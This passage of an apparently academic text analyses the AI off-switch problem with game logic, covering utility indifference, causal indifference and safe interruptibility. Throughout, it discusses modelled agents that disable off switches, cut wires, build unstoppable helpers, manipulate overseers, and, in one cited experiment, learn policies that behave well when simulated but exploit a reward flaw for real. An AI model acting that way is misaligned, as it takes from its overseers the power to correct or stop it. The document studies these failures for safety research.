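- ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(¬*off* ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off*): "H can leave R running for ever and keep the power to turn it off."

Their values at the start of the off-switch game depend on R's moves and on whether the switch still works after the act.

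| Version of the game | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(¬*off* ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | false | false | false |
| no bypass | true | false | false |
| no bypass, switch works after the act | true | true | false |
| no bypass or quit, switch works after the act | true | true | true |

Without bypass, H can force shutdown by pressing when R asks, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is true. But ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is false, because H can lose the power to shut R down even if R behaves well. If R waits and H allows the act, play enters *acted*, from which nobody can reach *off*. This makes *acted* a deadlock for H in the sense used in Alur and colleagues' processor example, where a formula of the same shape rules out states in which the processor has permanently lost access to the memory cell.

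The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(¬*off* ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off*) is false in the same version. H cannot ensure that R keeps running, because R may quit at the start. If R waits instead, H must either press the off switch, which turns R off, or allow the act, after which H can no longer turn R off.

If the switch works after the act, H can still press it in *acted*, and the last formula is false only because R can quit. It would be odd to demand that a safe machine be unable to switch itself off. The formula ⟨⟨H,R⟩⟩G(¬*off* ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off*) avoids this demand by letting R cooperate in staying on. It requires only that there be at least one run in which R stays on and H always has the power to stop it. Without bypass, the formula is false if the switch fails after the act and true if the switch still works.

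Each of the two lasting forms of power implies ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off*, since G includes the present moment, but neither implies the other. A machine that is permanently off satisfies ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off*, but H cannot leave it running. If H could also destroy the switch in the last version of the game, H could still keep R running under control by leaving the switch alone, but ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* would be false, because it requires that H be able to turn R off even after H's own mistakes. That requirement is a strong reason to prefer ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* for a system that will run for years under many operators.

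Carey and Everitt discuss a related test of control, credited to Turner, which asks whether the system would still obey if the human changed their mind. In their version, H has different values and acts on them, and R passes if H does at least as well as under shutdown. Under ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off*, H can change course in the middle of a run, but the formula does not require H to end up better off.

### Deadlines

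None of these formulas limits how long shutdown may take. Jamroga lists a law of ATL that provides a way to add a limit:

⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* ↔ *off* ∨ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off*

In words, H can force shutdown if R is off already or if H can force a next state from which H can force shutdown. Applying the law a fixed number of times and then stopping gives a deadline. For two steps, the formula is

*off* ∨ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X(*off* ∨ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X *off*).

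In the four-state game without bypass, this is true at the start, although ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X *off* is false there.

If H can force shutdown with certainty in a finite game structure, then H can do so within a number of steps no larger than the number of states, as de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman prove in *Concurrent Reachability Games* (2007). But this bound may be too large to be useful. Suppose that R has no bypass but can stall up to 50 times before it must ask or quit. Then ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is still true, but H may have to wait 52 steps: 50 for the stalling, one for R to ask and one for the press. Requiring shutdown within ten steps would reveal the problem.

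Sometimes the deadline is an event. ATL has a further operator, "until", which can express that H is able to turn R off before the act takes place:

⟨⟨H⟩⟩(¬*acted* until *off*)

Here *acted* is a label that is true once R has carried out the act. If we change the original game with bypass so that the switch works afterwards, H can always turn R off eventually, so ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is true. The formula with "until" is false, because R can bypass H and carry out the act first. Eventual shutdown may be enough if the act is harmless, but H needs the version with "until" if the act is irreversible.

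### When neither side can force the outcome

When H and R move simultaneously, H may be unable to force shutdown and R unable to force its survival, as in the two-socket example, where H had a single attempt. Now suppose that in each round H can send a shutdown signal through one of two channels while R simultaneously blocks one of them. If H picks the open channel, R shuts down. Otherwise they play another round.

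⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* and ⟨⟨R⟩⟩G¬*off* are both still false, for the same reason as with the sockets. Whatever strategy one player fixes, the other has a sequence of moves that defeats it.

H can do much better by tossing a coin. Whichever channel R blocks, the signal then gets through with probability 1/2 in each round, and the probability of shutdown within *n* rounds is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. After ten rounds this is about 99.9 per cent, and on average shutdown takes two rounds. It never becomes certain, since R might guess correctly every time. De Alfaro and colleagues analyse the same game with a snowball that one player throws at one of two windows while the other player stands behind one. They distinguish three grades of success:

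- *sure*: the player reaches the target on every possible run;
- *almost-sure*: the player reaches it with probability 1;
- *limit-sure*: for any probability below 1, however high, the player has a strategy that achieves at least that probability.

ATL requires success on every possible run (sure success), whereas the coin gives H success with probability 1 (almost-sure success). This matters for deadlines because sure success comes within a fixed time, while almost-sure success limits only the average time.

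Limit-sure success is weaker still. Suppose R has a jammer that works once, and H loses if it sends its signal in the same round that R uses the jammer. If R uses it while H is silent, H can send safely afterwards. If H sends in each round with probability 0.01, the jammer catches the signal with probability at most 0.01, so H succeeds with probability at least 0.99. By lowering the probability of sending in each round, H can bring its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes, but never to 1. Sending less often also delays the signal. With a probability of 0.01 per round, H takes 100 rounds on average to send it if R never uses the jammer.

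Neither ability formula separates good designs from bad ones here. The two-channel switch works half the time given a single attempt, and with probability 1 given unlimited attempts. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is false in both cases, as it is for the plug machine that R can grip for ever. The claim that R cannot force its survival is true in both cases of the two-channel switch, so distinguishing them requires probabilistic operators.

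The coin also helps H only if R cannot see H's choice in time to react. Alur and colleagues show how to model a player who can react within a step, by adding moves that depend on the other player's choice. In the two-channel game, R would have the extra move "block whichever channel H uses". The possible sequences of states remain the same, but R can now force its survival, so H's coin is useless. The same applies if R can predict the coin, for example because R has read the program that generates H's random numbers.

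### What follows from the AI's inability

Wang defines an inability operator as the negation of ability and works out its laws for a single step. Three of these laws matter most for a shutdown analysis.

If a player cannot ensure a goal, it cannot ensure any stronger goal either. So if R cannot ensure that it survives the round, it cannot ensure that it survives and finishes its task.

If a group cannot ensure a goal, neither can any of its members, but a group can sometimes ensure a goal that no member can ensure alone. Suppose that R and a copy of R can each block one of a signal's two channels. Neither can be sure of stopping the signal alone, because the other might block the same channel, but together they can block both. Proving separately that each AI cannot resist shutdown therefore does not prove that they cannot resist it together.

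When a coalition cannot ensure a goal, the other players cannot always ensure the opposite, as in the example of the two sockets. The exceptions are the coalition of all players and the empty coalition. If H and R together cannot bring something about in the next step, it will not happen in that step, whatever they do. If the empty coalition cannot ensure something, it is not bound to happen, and H and R together can prevent it. For any other coalition, inability guarantees only that each of its choices has some counter-move, and the players outside the coalition may not know which one they need.

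This is also why the gap closes when players move in turn with full information in a finite game structure. The checking procedure from the off-switch game computes the set of all states from which H can force shutdown. If it is H's turn at a state outside this set, all of H's moves stay outside, since otherwise the procedure would have added the state. If it is R's turn, at least one of R's moves stays outside, for the same reason. R can choose such a move every time, so play never enters the set, which contains all the off states. So whenever H cannot force shutdown, R can force its own survival.

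With simultaneous moves, this argument fails at the step where R has to choose. For each of H's moves, R has some reply that keeps play outside the collection, but the right reply may depend on H's move, which R cannot yet see. Full information matters for the same reason. If R blocks a channel first and H cannot see which one, H has to guess even though the players take turns.

When the gap is closed, randomising does not help H either. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that in turn-based games without chance events, if a player cannot reach the target with certainty, the opponent can keep the probability of success at 0. In the original off-switch game, R can do this by bypassing H.

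## Translating utility indifference

In the earlier example with a reward *c* for shutting down, R left the button alone only when *c* roughly matched the value of R's job. Designers of a real system might not know that value, and it could change while the system runs. Soares and colleagues give the example of an AI that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery, which gives it a reason to stay on. Utility indifference deals with this by giving R exactly what it expected to lose when H presses the button.

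### The correction term

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the method with a person who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI then has a reason to seize the detonator or take control of the person. It would lose that reason if it valued its own destruction as highly as successful defection. It might still defect, but it would gain nothing by securing the detonator first. But the designers can't set the two utilities equal by hand unless they know the utility of defection, and if they knew that, they would make it very low instead.

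Armstrong's solution groups all possible worlds that share the same history up to the critical event. From the utility of each world where the event happens, it subtracts the average utility of those worlds and adds the average utility of the worlds where the event does not happen. Both kinds of world then have the same average utility, so the AI is indifferent to the probability of the event.

Soares and colleagues apply this to the shutdown button. Let *a* be R's first action, N(*a*) the normal utility that R expects if H does not press after *a*, and S(*a*) the shutdown utility that R expects if H does. When H presses, R receives its shutdown utility plus the correction

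f(*a*) = N(*a*) − S(*a*).

Adding N(*a*) compensates R for the work it can no longer do, which removes the reason to prevent a press. Subtracting S(*a*) cancels whatever R expects from the shutdown itself, which removes the reason to cause one. If H presses with probability *p*, action *a* is worth

(1 − *p*) × N(*a*) + *p* × (S(*a*) + N(*a*) − S(*a*)) = N(*a*).

Both *p* and S(*a*) have dropped out, and N(*a*) concerns only the worlds in which H does not press. R therefore chooses its first action as if it were certain that H will not press. Once H has pressed, R can no longer change f(*a*), so its best option is to maximise its shutdown utility by shutting down.

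R acts as if H will not press, but it doesn't believe this. A designer could instead give R the false belief directly. The forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* advises against that, because a very intelligent system might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and it would still have a preference about the event and so a reason to undo the tampering.

### A worked case

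Suppose that R's task is worth 10, shutdown is worth 0, and H will press the button with probability 1/2. R can leave the button alone or disable it, which prevents H from pressing it but lowers R's utility by 1. Without the correction, leaving the button alone is worth 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5 and disabling it is worth 9, so R disables it. With the correction, R receives an extra 10 if H presses the button, so leaving it alone is worth 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × (0 + 10) = 10. Disabling it is still worth 9, so R leaves it alone.

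If the task's value rises to 50, the correction rises too, and R still prefers to leave the button alone, by 50 to 49. A fixed reward of 10 would no longer be enough, because leaving the button alone would be worth 30 and disabling it 49.

The corrected R leaves the button alone only because disabling it reduces R's utility. If disabling it had no effect on utility, both options would be worth 10 and the theory would not determine which R chooses. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that disabling the button might even bring a small benefit, because R could find another use for the button's parts. If that use is worth 0.1, disabling is worth 10.1 and R does it, as one would expect of an agent that assumes nobody will press the button. Carey also considers having R defer to H whenever it is indifferent. But R would be indifferent between shutting down and its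 best alternative whenever shutdown was an option, so it would have to defer too often for its autonomy to be of much use.

The correction is also undefined if R is certain that H will press. N(*a*) is then an average over worlds to which R assigns probability zero, so calculating it means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong therefore preferred to tie the method to something like a quantum measurement, whose outcome the AI cannot know in advance.

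Uncertainty about the task causes a different problem. In an example from Soares and colleagues, R gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5. R can also build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so N(*a*) is 10, and R builds the arm.

### A helper without a switch

Suppose R can also build a helper that has no off switch and raises the task's value to 12. If H presses the button, R stops but the helper keeps running. The designers anticipated this and set the shutdown utility of that outcome at −1,000. The correction is then 12 − (−1,000) = 1,012, which cancels the penalty. Building the helper is worth 12 whether or not H presses, so R builds it.

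Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, no penalty for a failed shutdown, however large, outweighs even the smallest gain in normal utility. R also would not accept even the slightest loss of utility to give the helper a switch. In their example, R writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction project and makes no effort to ensure that the machines stop on command.

This failure is hard to remove because it follows from what the method is meant to do. The correction makes R choose as it would if it cared only about the task and was certain that nobody would press the button, and such an agent would build the helper. Soares and colleagues report that a version by Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, avoids this failure, but that its agents still act as if they had false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

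### The same game structure with and without the correction

In the translated example, R first chooses *leave*, *disable* or *build*. After *leave* or *build*, H either presses the button, which cuts R's power directly, or lets R finish the task, after which the button no longer works. The label *off* is false while a helper is running.

The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is true after *leave*, because H can press. It is false after *disable*, because H cannot press, and after *build*, because a press stops only R. It is also false at the start, because R can choose *disable* or *build*.

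The correction changes only R's payoffs, so every ability formula keeps its truth value, but R's choice may lead to a different state. If *leave* and *disable* are R's only moves, the correction makes R switch from *disable* to *leave*, and H keeps the power to force shutdown. If *build* is also available, the corrected R chooses it, and H cannot stop the helper.

Indifference can therefore preserve a power that H already has, but it cannot create one. In Armstrong's scenario, the AI would be just as indifferent to an unconnected detonator. Likewise, in the original model of Soares and colleagues, where R carries out the shutdown itself, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is false even after *leave*, although the corrected R would shut down if H pressed.

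### What the method achieves

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) claims two advantages for utility indifference: designers can apply the correction to a reward function too complex for them to understand, and the resulting indifference should persist even if the agent becomes far more capable than the people controlling it. Neither advantage has a counterpart in an ability formula. Making ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* true by removing R's escape moves becomes harder as R becomes more capable.

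"'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards" distinguishes three goals: making a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence that event, making an agent act as if an event will never happen, and moving an agent smoothly from one reward function to another. The paper illustrates all three with a robot at a concert, whose first job is to give wristbands to visitors who are old enough to drink and whose second is to serve drinks to people with wristbands. If the robot maximises the sum of its rewards for the two jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks later. Its average reward is then 0.99 per visitor, compared with about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to those who look old enough. With a corrective reward at the point where the second job begins, the robot gives wristbands only to visitors who look old enough and still serves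 drinks to whoever has one.

Utility indifference also meets some of the 2015 criteria. Soares and colleagues prove that the corrected R shuts down after a press, that it will accept no loss, however small, merely to change the probability of a press, and that it otherwise pursues its normal goal. The last result is much stronger than the formula ⟨⟨H,R⟩⟩F *task*.

The correction may not last, however. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting it, and suggest making it slightly unbalanced so that it is more stable. Armstrong had expected a self-improving AI to stay indifferent in most circumstances, but warned that it might make other changes that defeat the purpose, such as raising the utility of defection in worlds where the critical event never happens. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) addresses this kind of concern with a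 safety layer for utility-maximising agents, and analyses the layer in a model where agents can reason about preserving their utility functions.

### Causal indifference

The coin and the helper cause problems because the correction makes R evaluate its actions only in worlds where H does not press. *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) describes a method that also evaluates them in a world where the button goes down. It uses a hidden mechanism controlled by a three-sided die. The mechanism has a very small probability of holding the button up whatever H does, and the same probability of pushing it down. Otherwise, the button responds to H as usual.

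R's utility counts only the two rare cases in which the mechanism acts:

score = *q* × (normal utility with the button held up) + (1 − *q*) × (shutdown utility with the button pushed down).

The designers choose the weight *q*, between 0 and 1. In both cases the mechanism sets the button's position, so R gains nothing by pressing the button or by keeping H away from it. But R has a reason to be ready for shutdown, because part of its score depends on what happens after a press. If *q* is 1/2, that part is half.

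Let *q* be 1/2, and let the shutdown utility be 0 if everything stops and −*k* if anything keeps running. Doubling the score, which does not affect R's choice, gives 10 + 0 = 10 for leaving the button alone, 9 + 0 = 9 for keeping H from pressing it, and 12 − *k* for building the helper. R does not build the helper if *k* is greater than 2. The table compares the methods for *k* = 3.

| R's first move | no correction | utility indifference | causal indifference | ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* after the move |
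|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave | 5 | 10 | 10 | true |
| disable | 9 | 9 | 9 | false |
| build | 4.5 | 12 | 9 | false |

Without a correction, R disables the button. Under utility indifference it builds the helper, and under causal indifference it leaves the button alone. The last column is the same in all three cases.

R declines to build the helper if the penalty *k* exceeds 2*q*/(1 − *q*), which is 18 for *q* = 0.9 and 198 for *q* = 0.99. This threshold grows without limit as *q* approaches 1, which fits Taylor's observation that a *q* very close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference.

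Causal indifference also removes the reason to build the arm in the coin example. With the mechanism holding the button up, the coin is worth 5 to R whether or not there is an arm. If R can block H's access to the button without losing utility, doing so is still worth exactly as much as leaving the button alone. Cutting the wire behind the button breaks this tie, because R then keeps running after a press and incurs the penalty.

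Taylor identifies two remaining problems. First, R acts as if the button's position had nothing to do with H's intentions. Other agents could exploit this by offering R bets that make sense only on that assumption, such as a bet that the button will stay up when H pushes it.

The second problem is that R, though now indifferent to the button, has a strong incentive to remove H's other ways of stopping it. Suppose that H will resort to something more drastic, such as explosives, if the button fails. If the mechanism holds the button up, H still tries to press it with probability 1/2 and then destroys R, so the task is worth only 5. If R can give up 1 unit of utility to manipulate H into not using the explosives, the task is worth 9. These are the same values that made the uncorrected R disable its button. The formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* covers both the button and the explosives, provided the modeller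 includes both among H's moves.

### When each method is sufficient

Carey and Everitt prove that each method works under certain conditions. Their standard is shutdown instructability, which requires *vigilance* as well as obedience and caution. H is vigilant if H requests shutdown whenever letting R continue would be worse in expectation. A policy is *weakly* shutdown instructable if R obeys the requests H actually makes, even if it might disobey others.

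Proposition 16 concerns utility indifference. With a large enough penalty for failing to shut down, the method produces a weakly shutdown instructable policy if:

1. every first action that is best for R's normal goal, assuming no shutdown request, leaves H vigilant;
2. after every such action, R can still obey;
3. whatever R's policy, H may request shutdown and may also not request it, each with a probability above zero;
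4. whatever R's policy, shutdown leaves H with an expected utility of at least zero.

Proposition 17 concerns causal indifference and has only two conditions. With a large enough penalty, the method produces a fully shutdown instructable policy if:

1. for every penalty above some level, the policies with the highest score leave H vigilant and allow shutdown without negative expected utility for H;
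2. R has at least one obedient policy.

The helper shows why the difference between the two conditions on obedience matters. Building the helper is the best first action for the task, but afterwards R cannot shut everything down, so the second condition of Proposition 16 fails. Proposition 17 requires only that some obedient policy exist, and R can follow one by leaving the button alone and not building the helper.

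One can write this condition as an ability formula in ATL\*:

⟨⟨R⟩⟩G(*press* → F *off*)

This means that R has a strategy under which every press leads to shutdown. Proposition 17 requires the formula to be true at the start, while Proposition 16 requires it to remain true after every first action that utility indifference might select. We can therefore use an ability formula to check one of the assumptions behind a result about incentives, even though the formula cannot express the result itself.

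The conditions of Proposition 16 are sufficient but not necessary. In the worked case without the helper, disabling the button reduces the probability of a request to zero, which violates the third condition. The corrected R still does not disable the button, because doing so carries a penalty of 1.

Vigilance is the most demanding assumption in both propositions, because neither method gives R a reason to keep H well informed. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which R can manipulate H, who may then fail to request shutdown even when shutdown would be better. R's normal utility rewards the manipulation, so under both methods R manipulates H and then obeys whatever H says. H's expected utility is then −1/4, compared with 0 if R had shut down.

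### Adding a move to improve the incentives

A newer method, from Hudson's (2025) *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes R's moves as well as its payoffs. It lets R refuse any shutdown or other change to its goal without penalty. The reward for each action is what R would expect to achieve under its original goal if it took that action and refused all changes. R receives a small bonus, δ, if it accepts them instead. When choosing an action, R considers only that action's reward, not later rewards.

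In the worked case, leaving the button alone is worth 10 if R refuses shutdown and 10 + δ if R accepts it. Disabling the button is worth 9 or 9 + δ. R therefore leaves the button alone and accepts shutdown. Disabling it would lose 1 unit of utility, and R could refuse shutdown without that loss. Methods of preventing shutdown that don't reduce R's utility can still produce a tie, so Hudson recommends making any interference with the shutdown channel reduce it at least slightly. Hudson also describes an extension to new agents created by the AI. In experiments with simple simulated grids, agents given standard training resisted changes, while those given the transformed goals accepted them.

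Hudson's method gives R the power to refuse shutdown and a reason to accept it. Because refusal is a new move for R, the method can change the truth value of ability formulas. After R has left the button alone, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *off* is true if the button cuts the power directly. If R can still refuse the shutdown, the formula is false and R can force its own survival.

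## Translating safe interruptibility, with probabilities

Utility indifference adjusts a utility function that the designers have written down, usually for a single press of the button. Many systems instead learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, and people may have to interrupt them repeatedly while they learn. Carey and Everitt describe interruptibility as the variant of utility indifference for sequences of decisions like these. The danger is that the system learns to treat the interruptions as part of its task.

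*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for going outside and carrying a box in, because the second job matters more. But it rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside is therefore worth 0.5 per job on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The shutdowns have changed its task, though nobody meant them to. By the same process, another robot might learn to disable its off switch.

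### Overriding the agent's actions

Orseau and Armstrong's first step is to make an interruption change what R does instead of what R observes. For a while R follows a different policy, such as stopping or backing away from a cliff, and its records look as if it had chosen those actions itself. An interruption scheme has three parts:

- the initiation function I gives, for each history so far, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly it calls for an interruption; it might be 1 whenever an operator has sent a stop signal;
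- the override policy chooses R's actions during an interruption;
- θ is the probability that the override takes hold when I is 1.

R then takes action *a* with probability

θ × I × (override's probability of *a*) + (1 − θ × I) × (R's own probability of *a*),

with an independent draw at each step.

θ is the probability that a press of the button works, not the probability that H presses it. Orseau and Armstrong count θ as part of the agent, not of the environment. Designers accept some failed presses because the agent has to try every action often enough to learn its value. If people stopped the robot every time it went outside, it would never discover that carrying a box earns a reward of 1. So θ starts below 1 and rises towards it.

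One schedule they prove slow enough is θ = 1 − *c*/√*n*, where *n* counts R's visits to the current state and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1, θ reaches 0.9 after 100 visits and 0.99 after 10,000. Another is θ = 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps. With *c* = 1, θ reaches 0.9 after about 22,000 steps and 0.99 after more than 10⁴³, although it reaches both values sooner with a smaller *c*.

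### What counts as safe

A learner is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every override policy, some schedule of θ rising to 1 makes R's own policy optimal in the limit for the task without interruptions. Although R learns from a history that includes interruptions, it must eventually act as if there will never be another. The strong version requires R's shortfall from the optimum to vanish, while the weak version requires only that the shortfall's average over time vanish.

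The warehouse robot passes if it ends up going outside. It then earns 0.5 per job as long as people keep stopping it in the rain, although it could earn 0.6 by sorting. A safely interruptible learner may therefore earn less than it could, and Orseau and Armstrong prove that the policy that earns the most under interruptions is in general not safely interruptible. A safely interruptible learner also does not prepare for being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong leave open what to do about scheduled interruptions, such as an hour of maintenance every night, for which people would want R to prepare.

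### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods. Both keep a table of estimates Q(*s*, *a*), the total future reward R can expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step they move the relevant estimate towards a target, where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state and γ is a discount on later rewards:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ × (the highest estimate for any action in *s*′)
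- Sarsa: *r* + γ × (the estimate for the action R actually takes in *s*′)

In this example, each of the robot's jobs is a separate episode, γ is 1, and θ is very close to 1. Going outside earns no reward in itself. The robot's next action is either to carry a box, for a reward of 1, or, if it rains, to stop under the override, for a reward of 0.

| Method | Next action used in the target | Estimate for going outside | Robot learns to |
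|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the best one, carrying | 1 | go outside |
| Sarsa | the one taken: carrying or stopping, half the time each | 0.5 | stay inside |
| Safe-Sarsa | the one its own policy would take, carrying | 1 | go outside |

The override changes which action the robot takes next but not which action is best, so it affects Sarsa's target but not Q-learning's. Safe-Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong's fix, computes the target using an action drawn from the robot's own policy, even when the override has made the robot do something else.

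Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible in the strong sense and that ordinary Sarsa is not, even in the weak sense. The positive results assume that there are finitely many states, that each is reachable from every other, and that R tries every action in every state infinitely often. They also construct an idealised learner, one that no real computer could run, that is weakly safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment.

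Whether a learning method ignores interruptions depends on the condition that its estimates satisfy in the limit, not on whether it is "off-policy" or "on-policy". Q-learning is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about the best policy while following another, and Sarsa is on-policy. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that a version of Sarsa much like Safe-Sarsa ignores interruptions even though it is on-policy. Evolution strategies, which score whole policies by the reward they actually earn, take interruptions fully into account. In one experiment, a supervisor simulated R's policy before a real task and aborted the task if the simulated R exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning's policy exploited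 the flaw in both, so the supervisor caught it.

Ignoring interruptions has a drawback, because the same learners also ignore damage to themselves. Langlois and Everitt also used a world with a bottle of whisky, which gives a small reward but makes many of R's later actions random. Q-learning left its off switch alone in one world but drank the whisky in the other, while evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

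### Several learners at once

Using a safely interruptible method for each of several agents is not enough to make the whole system safely interruptible. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, except when Bob's car behind is too close. Bob's car learns that following closely keeps both cars moving fast. Adam can still brake, but is now afraid to. In ability terms, ⟨⟨Adam⟩⟩X *braking* is still true, but ⟨⟨Adam⟩⟩X(*braking* ∧ ¬*crash*) is now false.

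The original definition does not extend well to multiple agents, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues replace it with two conditions. First, there must be a schedule in which θ rises to 1 and the agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often. Second, given the current tables, state and action, the way an agent updates its table must not depend on θ.

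Q-learners meet both conditions if they observe everyone's actions and keep an estimate for each combination, but not if they keep estimates only for their own actions. Suppose that agents A and B each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 if they match, and that the override makes A choose 0 and B choose 1. B currently prefers 1 but chooses at random 20 per cent of the time. When A chooses 0, they match with probability 0.1 without interruptions, but only 0.01 if θ is 0.9. A's estimate for 0 therefore depends on how often people interrupt B.

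The remedy is to tell every agent when any agent has been interrupted and have them all discard that step, which brings the probability back to 0.1. Discarding steps can distort learning. If the agents discarded every step that led into a certain state, they would conclude that the state was unreachable. The remedy works in this model because interruptions depend on the state and the actions but not on the outcome.

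### What the theorem assumes and what it proves

A game structure for one interruptible agent needs two states, *running* and *stopped*, and a chance player, Nature. At each step, H presses the button or does nothing, R chooses an action, and Nature determines whether the override succeeds. If H presses the button and the override succeeds, the next state is *stopped*, whatever R chose. Otherwise, R's action takes effect and the next state is *running*.

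H's power to interrupt R is thus part of the model before any learning starts. It is the same whether R uses Q-learning or Sarsa, so no ability formula can distinguish the two. The theorem adds a fact about the policy that R learns. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists Orseau and Armstrong's work among the formal results that people use to argue against the claim that dangerous AI would be hard to shut down. Their work supports that argument only in part, since it assumes that the button works and removes one reason for R to resist it.

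### Ability with a given probability

Plain ATL treats Nature as one more opponent. With θ = 0.9, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *stopped* is false in the running state, because the override might fail every time. Probabilistic ATL, the logic used in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight*, gives Nature's moves fixed probabilities instead. The formula

⟨⟨H⟩⟩P≥*d*(φ)

means that H has a strategy that makes φ true with probability at least *d*, whatever the other players do. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a version with deadlines, in which F≤*k* means "within *k* steps".

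Parker (2023), in *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking*, describes how to compute the highest probability that a player can guarantee. One starts with 1 for the target states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly updates each state from the values of its successors. Here H's best strategy is to press at every step. A press works with probability 0.9, and otherwise H has one step fewer to try again:

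- within one step: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- within two steps: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99
- within three steps: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999

So ⟨⟨H⟩⟩P≥0.99(F≤1 *stopped*) is false and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩P≥0.99(F≤2 *stopped*) is true. Without a deadline, the probability of reaching *stopped* is 1, although a run in which every press fails is still possible. The same operators can distinguish one attempt from many with the two-channel switch, where H's best strategy also involves chance.

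These figures depend on the draws being independent. Suppose instead that the override has a permanent hidden fault with probability 0.1 and otherwise always works. The first press still works with probability 0.9, but pressing again doesn't help, so H's probability of success never reaches 0.99. Pressing the button once on each of many machines could not distinguish the two designs.

### An agent that can damage the mechanism

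R can now also cut the wire between the button and the override, after which presses have no effect. If H presses at the first step while R cuts, the override takes hold with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the cut goes through and H can no longer trigger the override.

| Version | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent draws | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| hidden permanent fault | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
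| R can cut the wire | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| R has already cut the wire | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If H waits even one step before pressing, R can cut first, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩P≥0.9(F *stopped*) is false. The modeller also has to think of less obvious ways to do damage. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that a learner that knows nothing about a button may still discover that locking a door, which keeps the operator out, lets it keep earning reward.

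The theorem applies to such an agent only if the learner's environment includes the states in which the wire is cut, and if I is 0 in those states. It then implies that, in the limit, R cuts the wire only if doing so would be optimal in a world without interruptions. R might therefore still cut the wire to use it for something else, which is also a limitation of utility indifference.

Two of the theorem's conditions are also harmless in a simulation that resets after each episode but cause problems in a factory. R has to try every action in every state infinitely often, so it has to keep cutting the wire while it learns. Every state must be reachable from every other, so someone has to repair the wire after each cut.

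*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes such a simulation. R loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The direct route crosses a tile that, half the time, holds R in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. R can disable the interruption by first stepping on a button, which makes the route four steps longer. The direct route yields 42 points without an interruption and −100 with one, or −29 on average, while the detour always yields 38. A learner that takes account of interruptions should therefore disable them, while one that ignores them should take the direct route.

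Leike and colleagues found both behaviours. A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions. To get this result, they had to make Rainbow learn from the action the override carried out instead of the one Rainbow had proposed. Whether Rainbow avoids the button also depends on the layout, since a learner that ignored interruptions would still step on the button if it lay on the direct route.

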